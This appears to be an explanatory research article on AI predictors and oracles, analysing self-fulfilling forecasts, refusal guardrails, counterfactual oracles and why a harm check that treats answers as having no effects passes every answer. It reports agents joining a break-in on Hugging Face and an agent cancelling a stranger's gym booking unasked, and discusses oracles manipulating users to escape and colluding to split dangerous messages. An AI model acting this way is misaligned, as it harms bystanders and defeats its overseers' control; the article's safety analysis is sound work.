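# Estimating the harm of an answer while treating answers as having no effects

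## Predictors, refusal guardrails and answers that change what they predict

In AI safety research, a predictor is a system that only takes a question and returns a probability. For example, it might answer "Will this drug cure the disease?" with 0.7. Older writing calls such a system an oracle. Some researchers hope that predictors could provide much of what people want from advanced AI, with less risk than systems that act on their own. Their proposals often include two safety features. The first is that the predictor's answers should not be selected for their effects, and one way to achieve this is to ask every question as if the answer will have no effect. The second is a guardrail, which blocks an answer if releasing it would probably cause harm. But a guardrail has to forecast the effects of releasing an answer, which it can hardly do while assuming that the answer has none.

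### Why some researchers prefer a predictor to an agent

An agent acts on the world in pursuit of goals. The case against building very capable agents starts from the fact that nobody knows how to set their goals reliably. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, add that staying switched on and gaining power are useful for almost any goal, however innocent. A model can also acquire goals that its designers didn't give it. According to Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a model plausibly picks up human drives when it learns to imitate human text, and further training that rewards outputs for pleasing human raters pushes it towards outputs that steer people.

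Events in 2026 made the worry less abstract. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount how about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. They also describe a more ordinary case that may be more telling. An Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the list. The man asked it to undo the cancellation, but it could not.

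A predictor is meant to be incapable of this. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues break agency into intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and affordances (the range of actions open to a system). A bathroom scale's only affordance is displaying a weight. They aim to keep the intelligence and reduce the other two. Such a system could still know a lot about agents. Like a criminologist, it could predict what a swindler will do next without swindling anyone.

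The boundary between predictors and agents isn't sharp, though. Engineers can wrap a predictor in a scaffold, an ordinary program that selects which questions to put to it and what to release, and the combination may well be an agent even if the predictor alone is not. A predictor that can't move objects or connect to the internet also still has the same affordance as the scale, because it displays numbers that people act on.

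### Forecasts that change the event

Suppose a town follows an AI forecast of whether its petrol stations will run dry at the weekend. If the forecast is below 50%, drivers ignore it, and the chance of a shortage is 20%. If the forecast is 50% or higher, drivers rush to fill their tanks, and the chance rises to 98%. Forecasts of 20% and 98% are therefore both accurate, though the 98% forecast is self-fulfilling. Each is a self-consistent answer, meaning a probability that is still correct once people have heard it and reacted. No fact about the town's fuel supply determines which of the two the predictor should give.

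If the story changes slightly, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once announced. Suppose the drivers stay calm, but the fuel company sends extra tankers whenever the forecast is 10% or higher, which cuts the chance of a shortage from 20% to 2%. Any forecast of 10% or higher then makes the true chance 2%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 20%, so every number the predictor could announce is wrong. Forecasts like this are called self-defeating.

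Scholars keep rediscovering the phenomenon. Fornasiere and colleagues list some of its names, including the sociologist Robert Merton's "self-fulfilling prophecy" of 1948 and "performative prediction", the current term in machine learning.

The problem for a safety researcher is that a common way of scoring predictions can favor the answer that causes harm. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a shortage and 0 for none. If the stated probability p is also the true chance, the average penalty is p(1 − p). In the town with the jumpy drivers, announcing 20% brings an average penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, while announcing 98% brings 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. Both answers are correct, but the one that causes the shortage gets about one-eighth the penalty, because panic makes the weekend easier to predict.

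This matters even if the predictor has no preference for a shortage. If developers release its answers before collecting the penalties they train it on, training favours versions that announce 98%. Keeping whichever saved version of the model performed best in actual use has the same effect. Bengio and colleagues therefore want training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal may reward or select a predictor for the effects of its released answers. For most questions, such as when the tide will rise, this makes no difference because the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. It matters when many people act on the same number, as in markets or elections, where people very much want good forecasts.

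Fornasiere and colleagues describe a dilemma. A predictor that ignores its own influence will make systematic errors, while one that accounts for it may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling answers.

One response is the inert-answer query, a question asked on the assumption that the answer will affect nothing. For the town, that means asking how likely a shortage is if nobody hears the forecast. The only answer is 20%, so a preference or a badly designed score cannot affect which value is chosen. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that predictions could be made for an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or does not affect anything else, and gave election forecasts as a case where this would help. The drawback is that the answer can be inaccurate once people hear it. In the town with the attentive fuel company, the inert answer is also 20%, and releasing it makes it wrong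 by a factor of ten.

### Setting a forecast and seeing one

The alternative is to ask about the effects openly, and the literature does this with a notation from Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect. P(shortage | forecast = 98%) is the chance of a shortage given that one sees a forecast of 98%. Seeing that forecast is evidence about things that have already happened. For example, the refinery may be on strike and the forecaster may have known. P(shortage | do(forecast = 98%)) is the chance of a shortage if somebody sets the forecast to 98%, whatever the reasons for or against that number. Setting the forecast gives no evidence about the refinery, and it can affect the chance of a shortage only through the drivers who hear it.

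The do() marks that difference. A question of the form "what would happen if the system released answer q?" is an intervention query, with do(answer = q) written into it. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require that such a clause change only the predictor's probabilities for later events and leave those for earlier events alone. The notation also gives a compact definition of a self-consistent answer. It is any q for which

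q = P(event | do(answer = q)).

With the jumpy drivers, 20% and 98% both satisfy this equation. With the fuel company, nothing does.

An intervention query only covers what each possible release would lead to, one value of q at a time, so whoever built the scaffold must still write a rule for choosing what to release. Fornasiere and colleagues, who would use such queries in training, concede that getting accurate answers to them is an open problem. Most of the answers these queries cover are never released, so nobody observes what effects they would have had.

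### Refusal guardrails

The answering model, which replies to the user's question, first computes a candidate answer. Before anyone sees it, the guardrail estimates the probability that releasing it would lead to some specified harm. The scaffold, which is the surrounding software, compares that estimate with a threshold that people have set beforehand. It releases the answer if the estimate is below the threshold and withholds it if the estimate is above. The same check can apply to an agent's actions. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and a predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new vulnerability. The scaffold allows the installation only if those probabilities meet limits set in advance. There can also be intermediate outcomes, such as asking a person to approve.

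A guardrail that estimates the harm of an answer has to estimate the effects of releasing it, even when the text itself seems dangerous. Instructions for making a poison do harm only if somebody receives and follows them. The petrol forecast differs only in that it does harm through what people believe rather than through instructions they follow.

An estimate of harm also needs a baseline. For example, if the chance of a petrol shortage is already 20%, a guardrail that blocks any answer for which that chance is above 10% would block everything, even a weather forecast. The estimate should instead measure how much worse releasing the answer would make things, and the natural baseline is withholding it.

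The harms that people worry about most are rare, so an answer can make one many times more likely while barely changing its probability in absolute terms. Suppose that releasing an answer raises the chance of a disaster from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The probability rises by about 0.0001, the same as a move from 50% to 50.01%, which most people would consider negligible. Log-odds distinguish the two cases. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The move from 50% to 50.01% raises the log-odds by 0.0004, while the move from one in a million to one in ten thousand raises them by about 4.6, because the odds grow a hundredfold. The 2026 design of Bengio and colleagues sets its threshold on the rise in the log-odds of harm compared with giving no answer.

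### The Scientist AI programme

The most developed attempt to have both features is Scientist AI, the research programme of Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montréal in June 2025 to pursue it. LawZero (2025) says Scientist AIs would "learn to understand the world rather than act in it". In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. The system's first planned use is as a guardrail on other companies' agents, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. So far the programme consists mostly of designs and proofs. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the proofs cover only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals of its own,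 and leave out deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes.

Scientist AI is built around a predictor whose training target is a posterior, the set of probabilities that results from updating prior beliefs on a fixed body of data by Bayes' rule. The rule shifts belief towards the theories that made the data likely. In the petrol town, two theories about drivers might each start at 50%. Under the first, drivers ignore forecasts, and a weekend after a high forecast ends in a shortage 20% of the time. Under the second, they panic, and the figure is 98%. If the data consist of one weekend with a high forecast, when the pumps ran dry, Bayes' rule gives the panic theory a probability of 0.98/(0.98 + 0.20), or about 83%. The posterior chance of a shortage on the next weekend with a high forecast is then about 85%, the average of 98% and 20% weighted by belief in each theory.

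The prior and the data alone determine the 85% in that calculation. What anybody would like to happen, and what will happen if somebody publishes the number, play no part in it. This is why Bengio and colleagues treat the posterior as a model of honesty, in the restricted sense that it has no strategy. The posterior can still be mistaken if the data are limited or the prior is bad, and a real neural network will only approximate it.

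A posterior can also contain beliefs about the effects of answers, as the two theories about the drivers show, so a good predictor should in principle be able to supply the guardrail's estimates too. In 2025, LawZero's researchers proposed that the system could make its predictions as if it did not affect the world, and that another instance of the same system could block any prediction whose influence on the world would breach ethical guidelines. If the second instance also assumed that answers have no effects, it would find no harm in any of them and block nothing.

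Can one system coherently give answers as though they had no effects, yet withhold some of them because of the effects they would have? If so, can the guardrail be the same predictor asked a different question, or must it be a different model?

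## Why an answer assumed to have no effects always passes a harm check

A guardrail has to compare two futures, one in which people receive the candidate answer and one in which the system gives no answer. If H is the harmful event and q is the candidate, the harm of releasing q is

P(H | do(answer = q)) − P(H | do(answer = none)).

If the model that supplies these probabilities assumes that answers change nothing, the two futures are identical and the difference is zero for any q.

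### Harm as a comparison

The subtraction comes from philosophers' counterfactual comparative account of harm, which holds that an action harms a person if she would have been better off had nobody performed it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turned this idea into a formula that compares an action with a default action, such as giving a placebo. For a guardrail, the default action is withholding the answer.

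Their formula is stricter than the subtraction because it counts everyone the action leaves worse off and doesn't let benefits to other people cancel the losses. In their example, a disease kills 50 of every 100 untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60 and does nothing for the other 40, of whom 20 die. The second cures 80 and kills 20. Since 80 patients survive under either treatment, they are equally good by subtraction. But the first treatment kills nobody, while 10 of the 20 patients killed by the second would have lived without it.

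A guardrail that subtracts probabilities can also miss the harm an answer does to some people when the answer protects others. For example, the details of a software flaw help some people break in and others repair the flaw. Subtraction has the advantage of needing only two probabilities, each of which an experiment could in principle check. Counting the victims separately requires knowing what would have happened to the same person under both actions, which nobody can observe.

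Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that comparing an outcome with what would otherwise have happened can miss a harm. In one of their cases, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake. Nearby rebels were about to kill everyone in the camp, so the refugees would have died anyway and the comparison shows no difference. Under their definition, an action harms a person if the person ends up below some default level of well-being and the action, rather than an alternative, caused the worse outcome. When they test for causation, they may hold some facts as they actually were. The rebels did not kill anyone, and with that fact fixed, the refugees live if the drone does not strike.

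Suppose an attacker gets a recipe from an AI system but would otherwise have found it on a website an hour later. If we subtract the harm that would have happened anyway, the release did no harm, even though the attacker used the system's copy. Bengio and colleagues accept this result in their 2026 design, which counts only the risk that releasing an answer adds over withholding it.

Choosing the baseline is partly a value judgement. Beckers and colleagues point out that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Similarly, a forecaster who says nothing about the weather for a picnic probably harms no one, while one who withholds a flood warning may well harm people. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option, and say that cases where it carries risks need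 separate analysis. A badly chosen baseline can also rule out harm by definition. If harm means a worse outcome than a default action would produce, the default action is never harmful, so a guardrail whose default was to answer as usual would never block the usual answer.

Whether an answer counts as harmful also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, to avoid hitting a stationary car and injuring him more severely. The manufacturer compares the swerve with doing nothing, while the driver compares it with a warning, which he thinks would have let him avoid both collisions. Like the manufacturer, a guardrail that compares releasing an answer only with withholding it may overlook a safer option.

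### The proof

Suppose that, in the model, no causal path leads from answers to anything else. Setting the answer then cannot change the probability of H, so for every q:

1. P(H | do(answer = q)) = P(H) = P(H | do(answer = none)).
2. Therefore P(H | do(answer = q)) − P(H | do(answer = none)) = P(H) − P(H) = 0.

The first line applies a rule from the do-calculus, Judea Pearl's three rules for manipulating expressions that contain do(). The rule appears in both *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) and *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), and gives the conditions for deleting an intervention without changing the probability of an outcome. In the simplest case, one draws the model as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, then erases every arrow that points into the variable being set. If no path then links that variable to the outcome, the intervention makes no difference to the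 outcome. In a model where answers cause nothing, no arrows leave the answer either, so erasing the arrows into it leaves it with no links.

The proof works for any H, so a better list of harms would not help. A different definition of harm would not help either. If answers cause nothing, everyone fares the same whether or not the system answers, so the formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm. The definition of Beckers and colleagues requires the answer to have caused the bad outcome, which it cannot have done. Comparing log-odds instead of probabilities also gives zero.

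Replacing the comparison with a limit on P(H | do(answer = q)) would make the check block either every answer or none, because in this model that probability is P(H) for every answer.

Bengio and colleagues note that their measure of the risk from a system is correctly zero when the system's outputs cannot influence the harmful event. A model that wrongly assumes its outputs have no influence also produces zero, so a reader can't tell from the number alone which case applies.

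### A forecast of a bank run

This example uses invented numbers. A bank is in some trouble, and its depositors follow an AI system's forecasts. The harmful event is a run on the bank. If the system publishes nothing, the chance of a run is 0.04. If it publishes a forecast of 0.10 or less, the depositors calm down and the chance falls to 0.02. If it publishes a higher forecast, they panic and the chance rises to 0.60.

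An inert-answer query returns a chance of 0.04, but that number becomes wrong once depositors read it, because it calms them and the chance falls to 0.02. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces such errors to the premise "I never learn this answer", which anyone who asks a question and reads the answer knows is false.

For the bank, that error is small and even welcome, but the harm check has a much bigger problem. The self-consistent answers are 0.02 and 0.60, which a guardrail should be able to tell apart easily.

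| Published forecast | Chance of a run once published | Real change from withholding | Change if answers have no effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.56 | 0 |

Publishing 0.02 halves the risk and publishing 0.60 multiplies it by fifteen, but a check that assumes inert answers scores them the same.

The system can propose a harmful answer even when it doesn't select answers for their effects. With the original bank, the inert-answer query returns 0.04, so the system would not propose 0.60. But suppose the bank is weaker, so that the chance of a run with no forecast is 0.12, and depositors still panic at anything above 0.10. The query now returns 0.12, and publishing that number raises the chance of a run to 0.60. The inert check misses this harm because the added risk is computed as if publication left the chance of a run at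 0.12, which gives 0.12 − 0.12 = 0.

A refusal to answer can also have effects. Heitzig treats it as one more output that people react to, and uses the result of that reaction as a baseline. A refusal to give a forecast might alarm depositors. In the example it doesn't, so the chance of a run is 0.04 both when the forecast has no effect and when the system refuses to give one. If refusals did alarm depositors, those two chances would differ, and the guardrail would need to use the chance of a run after a refusal.

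### A weapon recipe

In the bank example, the user asks about the harmful event itself. In a second invented case, the user asks whether a recipe for a weapon would work, and the harmful event is an attack. The recipe works with probability 0.9, whether or not the system releases an answer. However, releasing the answer raises the chance of an attack from 0.001 to 0.003, because people are more willing to make a weapon if they know that the recipe is sound.

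The inert-answer query returns 0.9, the only answer that is still correct after the user has read it. But releasing that answer triples the risk of an attack. The inert check misses this increase because it assumes the answer has no effects, so it uses the same risk with and without the answer and gives 0.001 − 0.001 = 0.

Solving the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts is therefore not enough to prevent harm. Ignoring an answer's effect on the event in question determines which answer to give, but a harm check that also ignores the answer's other effects will pass every answer.

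The fault would also be hard to notice in testing. For most questions, the answer doesn't affect what is true, so a system that assumed its answers had no effects could still score very well on accuracy. This includes questions about toxins and software flaws, which are among the main things a guardrail should screen.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* works through a similar example. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to a harm on the designers' list, so the scaffold withholds it. To get the 30%, the predictor has to model what people would do with the answer. LawZero sees no special difficulty in this, because the effects of a prediction are more causes and effects to model.

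### Three meanings of "no effects"

The proof requires a model in which answers cause nothing. But treating a predictor's answers as having no effects may mean building that belief into the model, making it a condition of a single question, or limiting what training may reward.

If the assumption that answers have no effects is a belief built into the model, the proof applies in full. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) define the harm that an AI system perceives in a decision by comparing it with a baseline decision inside the system's own model of the world. They call a system grounded if its predictions about the results of its decisions match what happens. A system that assumes its answers have no effects is not grounded when they do have effects, and it perceives no harm in releasing them, however much harm they do.

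With this meaning, one model cannot meet both requirements. In the bank example, the guardrail needs the chance of a run to be 0.60 if the system publishes 0.60, and 0.04 if it publishes nothing. The built-in belief that answers have no effects requires those two chances to be equal. A model with this belief can still be coherent, but some of its probabilities are false, and a guardrail that relies on them will let every answer through.

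A model underestimates harm even if it gives only partial weight to the assumption that answers have no effects. Suppose it gives 90% weight to the theory that depositors ignore forecasts and 10% to the correct theory, that they react to them. Its estimate of the harm of publishing 0.60 is then 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.056, a tenth of the real figure. A guardrail that blocked only increases of 0.10 or more would allow the forecast.

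A condition on a single question does not have this problem. The model still represents how depositors respond to forecasts, and leaves that response out only when answering that question. An engineer can use one model of a bridge to calculate the strain on it both when it is empty and when a lorry is crossing. In the same way, one model can return 0.04 for the inert-answer query and 0.60 for an intervention query about publishing 0.60 without contradiction, because the two queries describe different situations.

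This permits both queries but doesn't specify which one should determine whether an answer is released. One natural arrangement is to use the inert-answer query to produce a candidate answer and intervention queries to decide whether to release it. For the weaker bank, the scaffold would get 0.12 as the candidate, find that publishing it raises the chance of a run from 0.12 to 0.60, and withhold it. The queries don't require this arrangement, so whoever writes the scaffold has to choose it. The arrangement also doesn't solve the accuracy problem. For the stronger bank, 0.04 passes the harm check but is twice the true chance of a run once people have read it.

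The condition also needs careful wording, because the guardrail's estimate is itself an answer. Suppose the scaffold begins every question, including those about harm, with "assume that the answer has no effect". If "the answer" means the guardrail's own estimate, the condition causes no problem, because the question already specifies whether the system releases the forecast. But if "the answer" means the forecast, the estimated harm is zero again.

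As a limit on training, "no effects" means never rewarding a predictor for what its released answers bring about. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that their version of this limit still allows training on questions about consequences, including harmful ones. LawZero gives the example of a World Cup footballer who could forecast a defeat and then lose on purpose. A player who gains nothing from an accurate forecast no longer has that reason to lose, but still knows that playing badly leads to defeat.

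The limit on training therefore doesn't stop a predictor from estimating an answer's effects. A predictor that has learned how depositors behave can still estimate that publishing 0.60 adds 0.56 to the chance of a run. But the limit doesn't ensure that the predictor has learned how depositors behave. Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor that always returns the same probability meets their formal version of the requirement. Such a predictor would estimate the same chance of harm whether an answer was released or withheld, so its guardrail would pass every answer too.

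## The counterfactual oracle, which is scored only when nobody reads its answer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call a system a counterfactual oracle if it earns a reward for accuracy only in the occasional episodes when a random event hides its answer from everyone. This is one way to make a system answer as though nobody will read the answer. The system doesn't need a false belief that its answers have no effects, because they have none in the episodes that are scored.

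### How the erasure works

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst-case oracle, an arbitrarily intelligent system that maximises its reward and can compose at least one message that would persuade its users to let it out. Escaping brings the maximum reward, so an ordinary oracle would send that message. If the users switched the oracle off before reading anything, it would have nothing to gain by escaping, but it would also have no reason to give useful answers.

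Their solution handles each question in four steps:

1. A user asks for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle outputs a number o.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. The probability of an erasure is small.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read o.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads o. An automated system waits for the outcome, compares it with o and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

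The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)², which is the squared penalty from the petrol example with a minus sign. Suppose erasures happen with probability ε, and F has mean μ and variance v when nobody reads the answer. The oracle's average reward under this rule is then

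−ε × [v + (μ − o)²].

The oracle can't change μ or v, because nobody reads its answer in the episodes that determine them. Its best answer is therefore o = μ, the average outcome when nobody reads the answer. ε affects how often the oracle gets feedback, but not which answer is best.

In the petrol town, the squared penalty favoured announcing 98%. But after an erasure, no driver hears the forecast, so the chance of a shortage stays at 20%. The average penalty is then about 0.77 for answering 98% and 0.16 for answering 20%.

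In machine-learning terms, an erasure just selects an episode for training, as Wei Dai (2019) points out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The random draw that decides whether to erase an answer happens after the oracle answers, and the oracle can't predict it, so the oracle can't behave well in training episodes and differently in the rest.

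The method only works for questions whose right answer the automated system can find after an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody must test the treatment whenever the answer is erased. People also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle would then forecast a world in which they read the second oracle's answer, so oracles would again influence the outcome.

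Some questions need a commitment in advance. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask oracles, Armstrong considers how to choose among a million AI safety projects. The funders promise that after an erasure they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others. Armstrong concedes that a counterfactual oracle's answer might not mean anything real to its users, because it describes a world they don't live in.

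### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast is erased before anyone reads it, company i earns 26 − i, so company 1 earns 25 and company 26 earns nothing. If investors and customers see the forecast, it is partly self-fulfilling, and the company earns 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. Company 20 would earn 6 without a forecast, so a published forecast of 6 raises its profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

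The plot shows two error curves against the number of erasures, because the network learns only from erased episodes. The mean squared error in those episodes falls to zero. The error in episodes where people read the forecast should settle at a higher level, which can be calculated from the formulas. Once the network has learned the no-reader profit p for each company, publishing p produces a profit of 1.3p, so the forecast is too low by 0.3p. If all 26 companies come up equally often, the mean squared error in the episodes with readers is about 19.1. Further training can't reduce it, because the network is already giving the answers that earn the most reward.

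An accurate public forecast did exist. A self-consistent answer q must satisfy q = 0.7p + 0.6q, which gives q = 1.75p, or 10.5 for company 20. The counterfactual oracle's scoring doesn't reward finding that answer, which shows the practical effect of Heitzig's objection that the oracle's answers describe the wrong world.

The experiment illustrates the design more than it tests it, because both curves follow from the formulas once the network has learned 26 numbers. A network this small couldn't manipulate anyone, so the claim that the design removes manipulation rests on the argument about rewards.

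### Separating the incentive from the ability

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) presents that argument in diagrams. Like Pearl's, these diagrams have arrows from causes to effects, but they also mark the system's decisions and rewards. Roughly, a system can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the system's reward. For an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow leads from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer, and another leads from the state of the world to the reward, because the outcome determines whether the answer was right. The system therefore has an incentive to influence the world and a way to do it, for example by making a self-fulfilling forecast.

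In one account of the counterfactual oracle, a biased coin chooses between two modes. In read mode, people read the answer and the reward is always zero, which removes the causal diagram's arrow from the state of the world to the reward. In reward mode, nobody reads the answer, which removes the arrow from the answer to the state of the world, and a machine gives a reward of 1 if the answer was correct and −1 if it was not.

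| Set-up | Can the answer affect the world? | Can the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | Yes | Yes |
| Read mode | Yes | No |
| Reward mode | No | Yes |

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw the same oracle as a twin network, which contains two copies of the world. Both copies receive the same answer, but people read it only in the actual world, and the reward depends only on the counterfactual one. Everitt and colleagues also note that ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, can have a similar effect. If the model's outputs didn't influence those examples, the model keeps answering after release as if its answers didn't affect the outcome, even when they do.

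The table entry that matters for a guardrail is the "yes" under read mode. A true answer that helps someone build a weapon does its damage through the arrow that entry refers to. The answer can still have effects even though the diagrams establish that the oracle gains nothing from them.

One possible fix is to penalise the oracle whenever a released answer leads to harm, but this would restore the arrow from the world to the reward in read mode, where the oracle can affect the world. For the weaker bank in the earlier example, where depositors panic at any forecast above 0.10, a large enough penalty for runs would lead the oracle to report 0.10 instead of the no-reader figure of 0.12. Depositors might be better off, but the oracle would be choosing its answer for its effects, which the erasures were supposed to prevent.

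### Holtman's blank screen

The original design occasionally erases an answer that people wanted. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, avoids this by erasing answers only inside the system's model. The oracle learns from observation how the real world behaves. It then chooses its answer using an altered copy of what it has learned, called the planning world, where people always see a blank screen. The real screen shows the answer that best predicts later events in the planning world.

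The learning system has to predict how people behave when the screen is blank, but it has no direct data on this because the screen is never blank in the real world. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design gets this data from real erasures. Holtman suggests using past episodes in which people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer would have told them as little about the current question as a blank screen.

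Holtman's version is better suited to adding a guardrail, though he doesn't propose this use. Its learning system gets data on what happens after people read answers, so the learned model could in principle be run with the candidate answer on the screen and again with the screen blank, to compare the chances of harm. Holtman's paper does describe a comparable safety system for AI agents, which could shut an agent down when its model predicts too high a chance that the agent will breach a protected zone.

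### What the oracle reports about harm

Suppose a scaffold uses Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle as its own guardrail. In the original bank example, the chance of a run is 0.04 with no forecast but 0.60 after an alarming one. The scaffold queries the oracle for the chance of a run given each of three possible answers from the oracle: 0.02, 0.04 and 0.60. In scored episodes, the depositors never see the answer, so a run follows 4% of the time whichever number the oracle gave. The oracle therefore learns to return 0.04 for all three queries, and the estimated harm of each answer is zero, as it was for a model that treated its answers as having no effects.

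Experience does not correct this. If the oracle forecasts 0.12 for the weaker bank, people will usually read the forecast, and a run then follows 60% of the time. But the oracle receives a reward of zero whether or not there is a run, so it has no reason to answer differently next time. A very intelligent oracle might still work out from its general knowledge how depositors would react, but its reward would not encourage it to report that.

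A separate oracle, with its own random erasures, could be scored on its forecasts of the effects of the first oracle's answers, which would provide the missing feedback. As with the medical treatment, this works only if people carry out the action in question when the second oracle's estimate is erased. For example, an estimate of what happens after publishing 0.60 can be scored only if somebody publishes 0.60. Training the guardrail would therefore require occasionally letting through answers it is meant to stop.

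Detecting rare harms by comparing read answers with hidden ones would require letting far too many of those harms happen. Suppose people put 100,000 questions about weapon recipes to a counterfactual oracle, and erasures hide 1% of the answers. As in the earlier example, reading an answer raises the chance of an attack from 0.001 to 0.003. The 99,000 answers that people read would lead to about 297 attacks, roughly 200 more than if nobody had read them. The 1,000 hidden answers would be followed by about one attack. If reading the answers made no difference, we would expect about three, but chance alone could easily reduce that to one. So even after 200 extra attacks, there would be only weak evidence that the answers were to blame. A guardrail against severe harms therefore has to predict them from other knowledge instead of waiting for examples.

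### The oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the low-bandwidth oracle, which always has readers but must choose its answer from a short list. People check the list beforehand to make sure no answer on it could lead to the oracle's escape. In the most extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". Alternatively, the oracle's designers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers. In one of the paper's examples, the oracle must choose which of n companies will have the best-performing stock over the next week. If the chosen company ranks r-th, the reward is (n − r)/(n − 1), which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst.

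The list is the closest thing in the paper to a guardrail, since people inspect every possible answer before the oracle can give it. But they look for messages that would free the oracle, and a short true answer can do other harm. If someone asks whether the weapon recipe works, "yes" helps an attacker about as much as a probability of 0.9.

Short answers that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that messages of up to five bits are safe, and that somebody wants the answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. Two oracles could each supply half of it. If people can't check one half before receiving the other, the oracles may collude to split a dangerous message into two harmless-looking pieces. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding each answer before asking for the next. That removes the opportunity to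 collude, but a user could still assemble harmful instructions from a series of correct, innocuous answers.

People read every answer this oracle gives, and its reward depends on what happens next, so it also has an incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer is the same whether the oracle answers or stays silent. If the listed answers are 20% and 98%, the petrol question fails this test, because 20% is best if the oracle stays silent and 98% is best if it answers. The recipe question passes, because the recipe works or fails regardless of who reads about it. By the paper's standard it is a good question to ask, even though answering it triples the risk of an attack.

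### What has to come from outside

Neither oracle, then, checks whether a true answer is harmful. An erasure may hide a harmful answer, but only by chance. Otherwise, users depend on the judgment of whoever asks the questions or draws up the list.

This criticism is unfair because the design was not meant to provide such a check. Armstrong and O'Rourke set out to build oracles that would not manipulate their users into releasing them. By that standard, an oracle that correctly confirms a weapon recipe is working as intended. Dai objects to their description of the two designs as both safe and useful, but the problems Dai lists also concern the oracle's own errors and incentives, not harm from honest answers. For example, a hostile agent might gain control of the reward signal, or training might produce a model that optimises for something its designers didn't intend.

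Even so, an honest answer can contain manipulative text. One entry in Armstrong's contest proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, if nobody saw the oracle's answer. A commenter asked what would happen if another AI would have written some of those posts to manipulate people. The oracle would have no motive to manipulate anyone, but its accurate prediction would reproduce the manipulative text. The reply suggested predicting posts on a more secure forum, such as a private one inside a safety team. That makes manipulative text less likely, but it doesn't add any check of the text itself.

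A guardrail has to come from outside the oracle, but the oracle's scoring makes one easier to add. When there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero whether the guardrail releases its answer or withholds it, so it gains nothing by disguising a dangerous answer as a safe one. A model rewarded for each answer it got past the guardrail would have an incentive to disguise dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues, who cited the counterfactual oracle in their 2025 proposal, added a guardrail of this kind.

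The random draw has to come before the guardrail's decision. Suppose instead that the guardrail acted first and the oracle received a reward of zero for any blocked answer. Under the squared penalty, rewards for accuracy are never above zero, and on uncertain questions even the best forecast averages below zero. The oracle could then score higher by giving an answer alarming enough for the guardrail to block.

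## The Bayesian harm bound, a guardrail that judges another system's actions

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) put the guardrail outside the system it checks. The guardrail rejects an agent's proposed action if the estimated chance of harm is above a threshold. The true chance is unknown because nobody knows exactly how the world works, but the researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, a guardrail can calculate a number that the true chance is unlikely to exceed.

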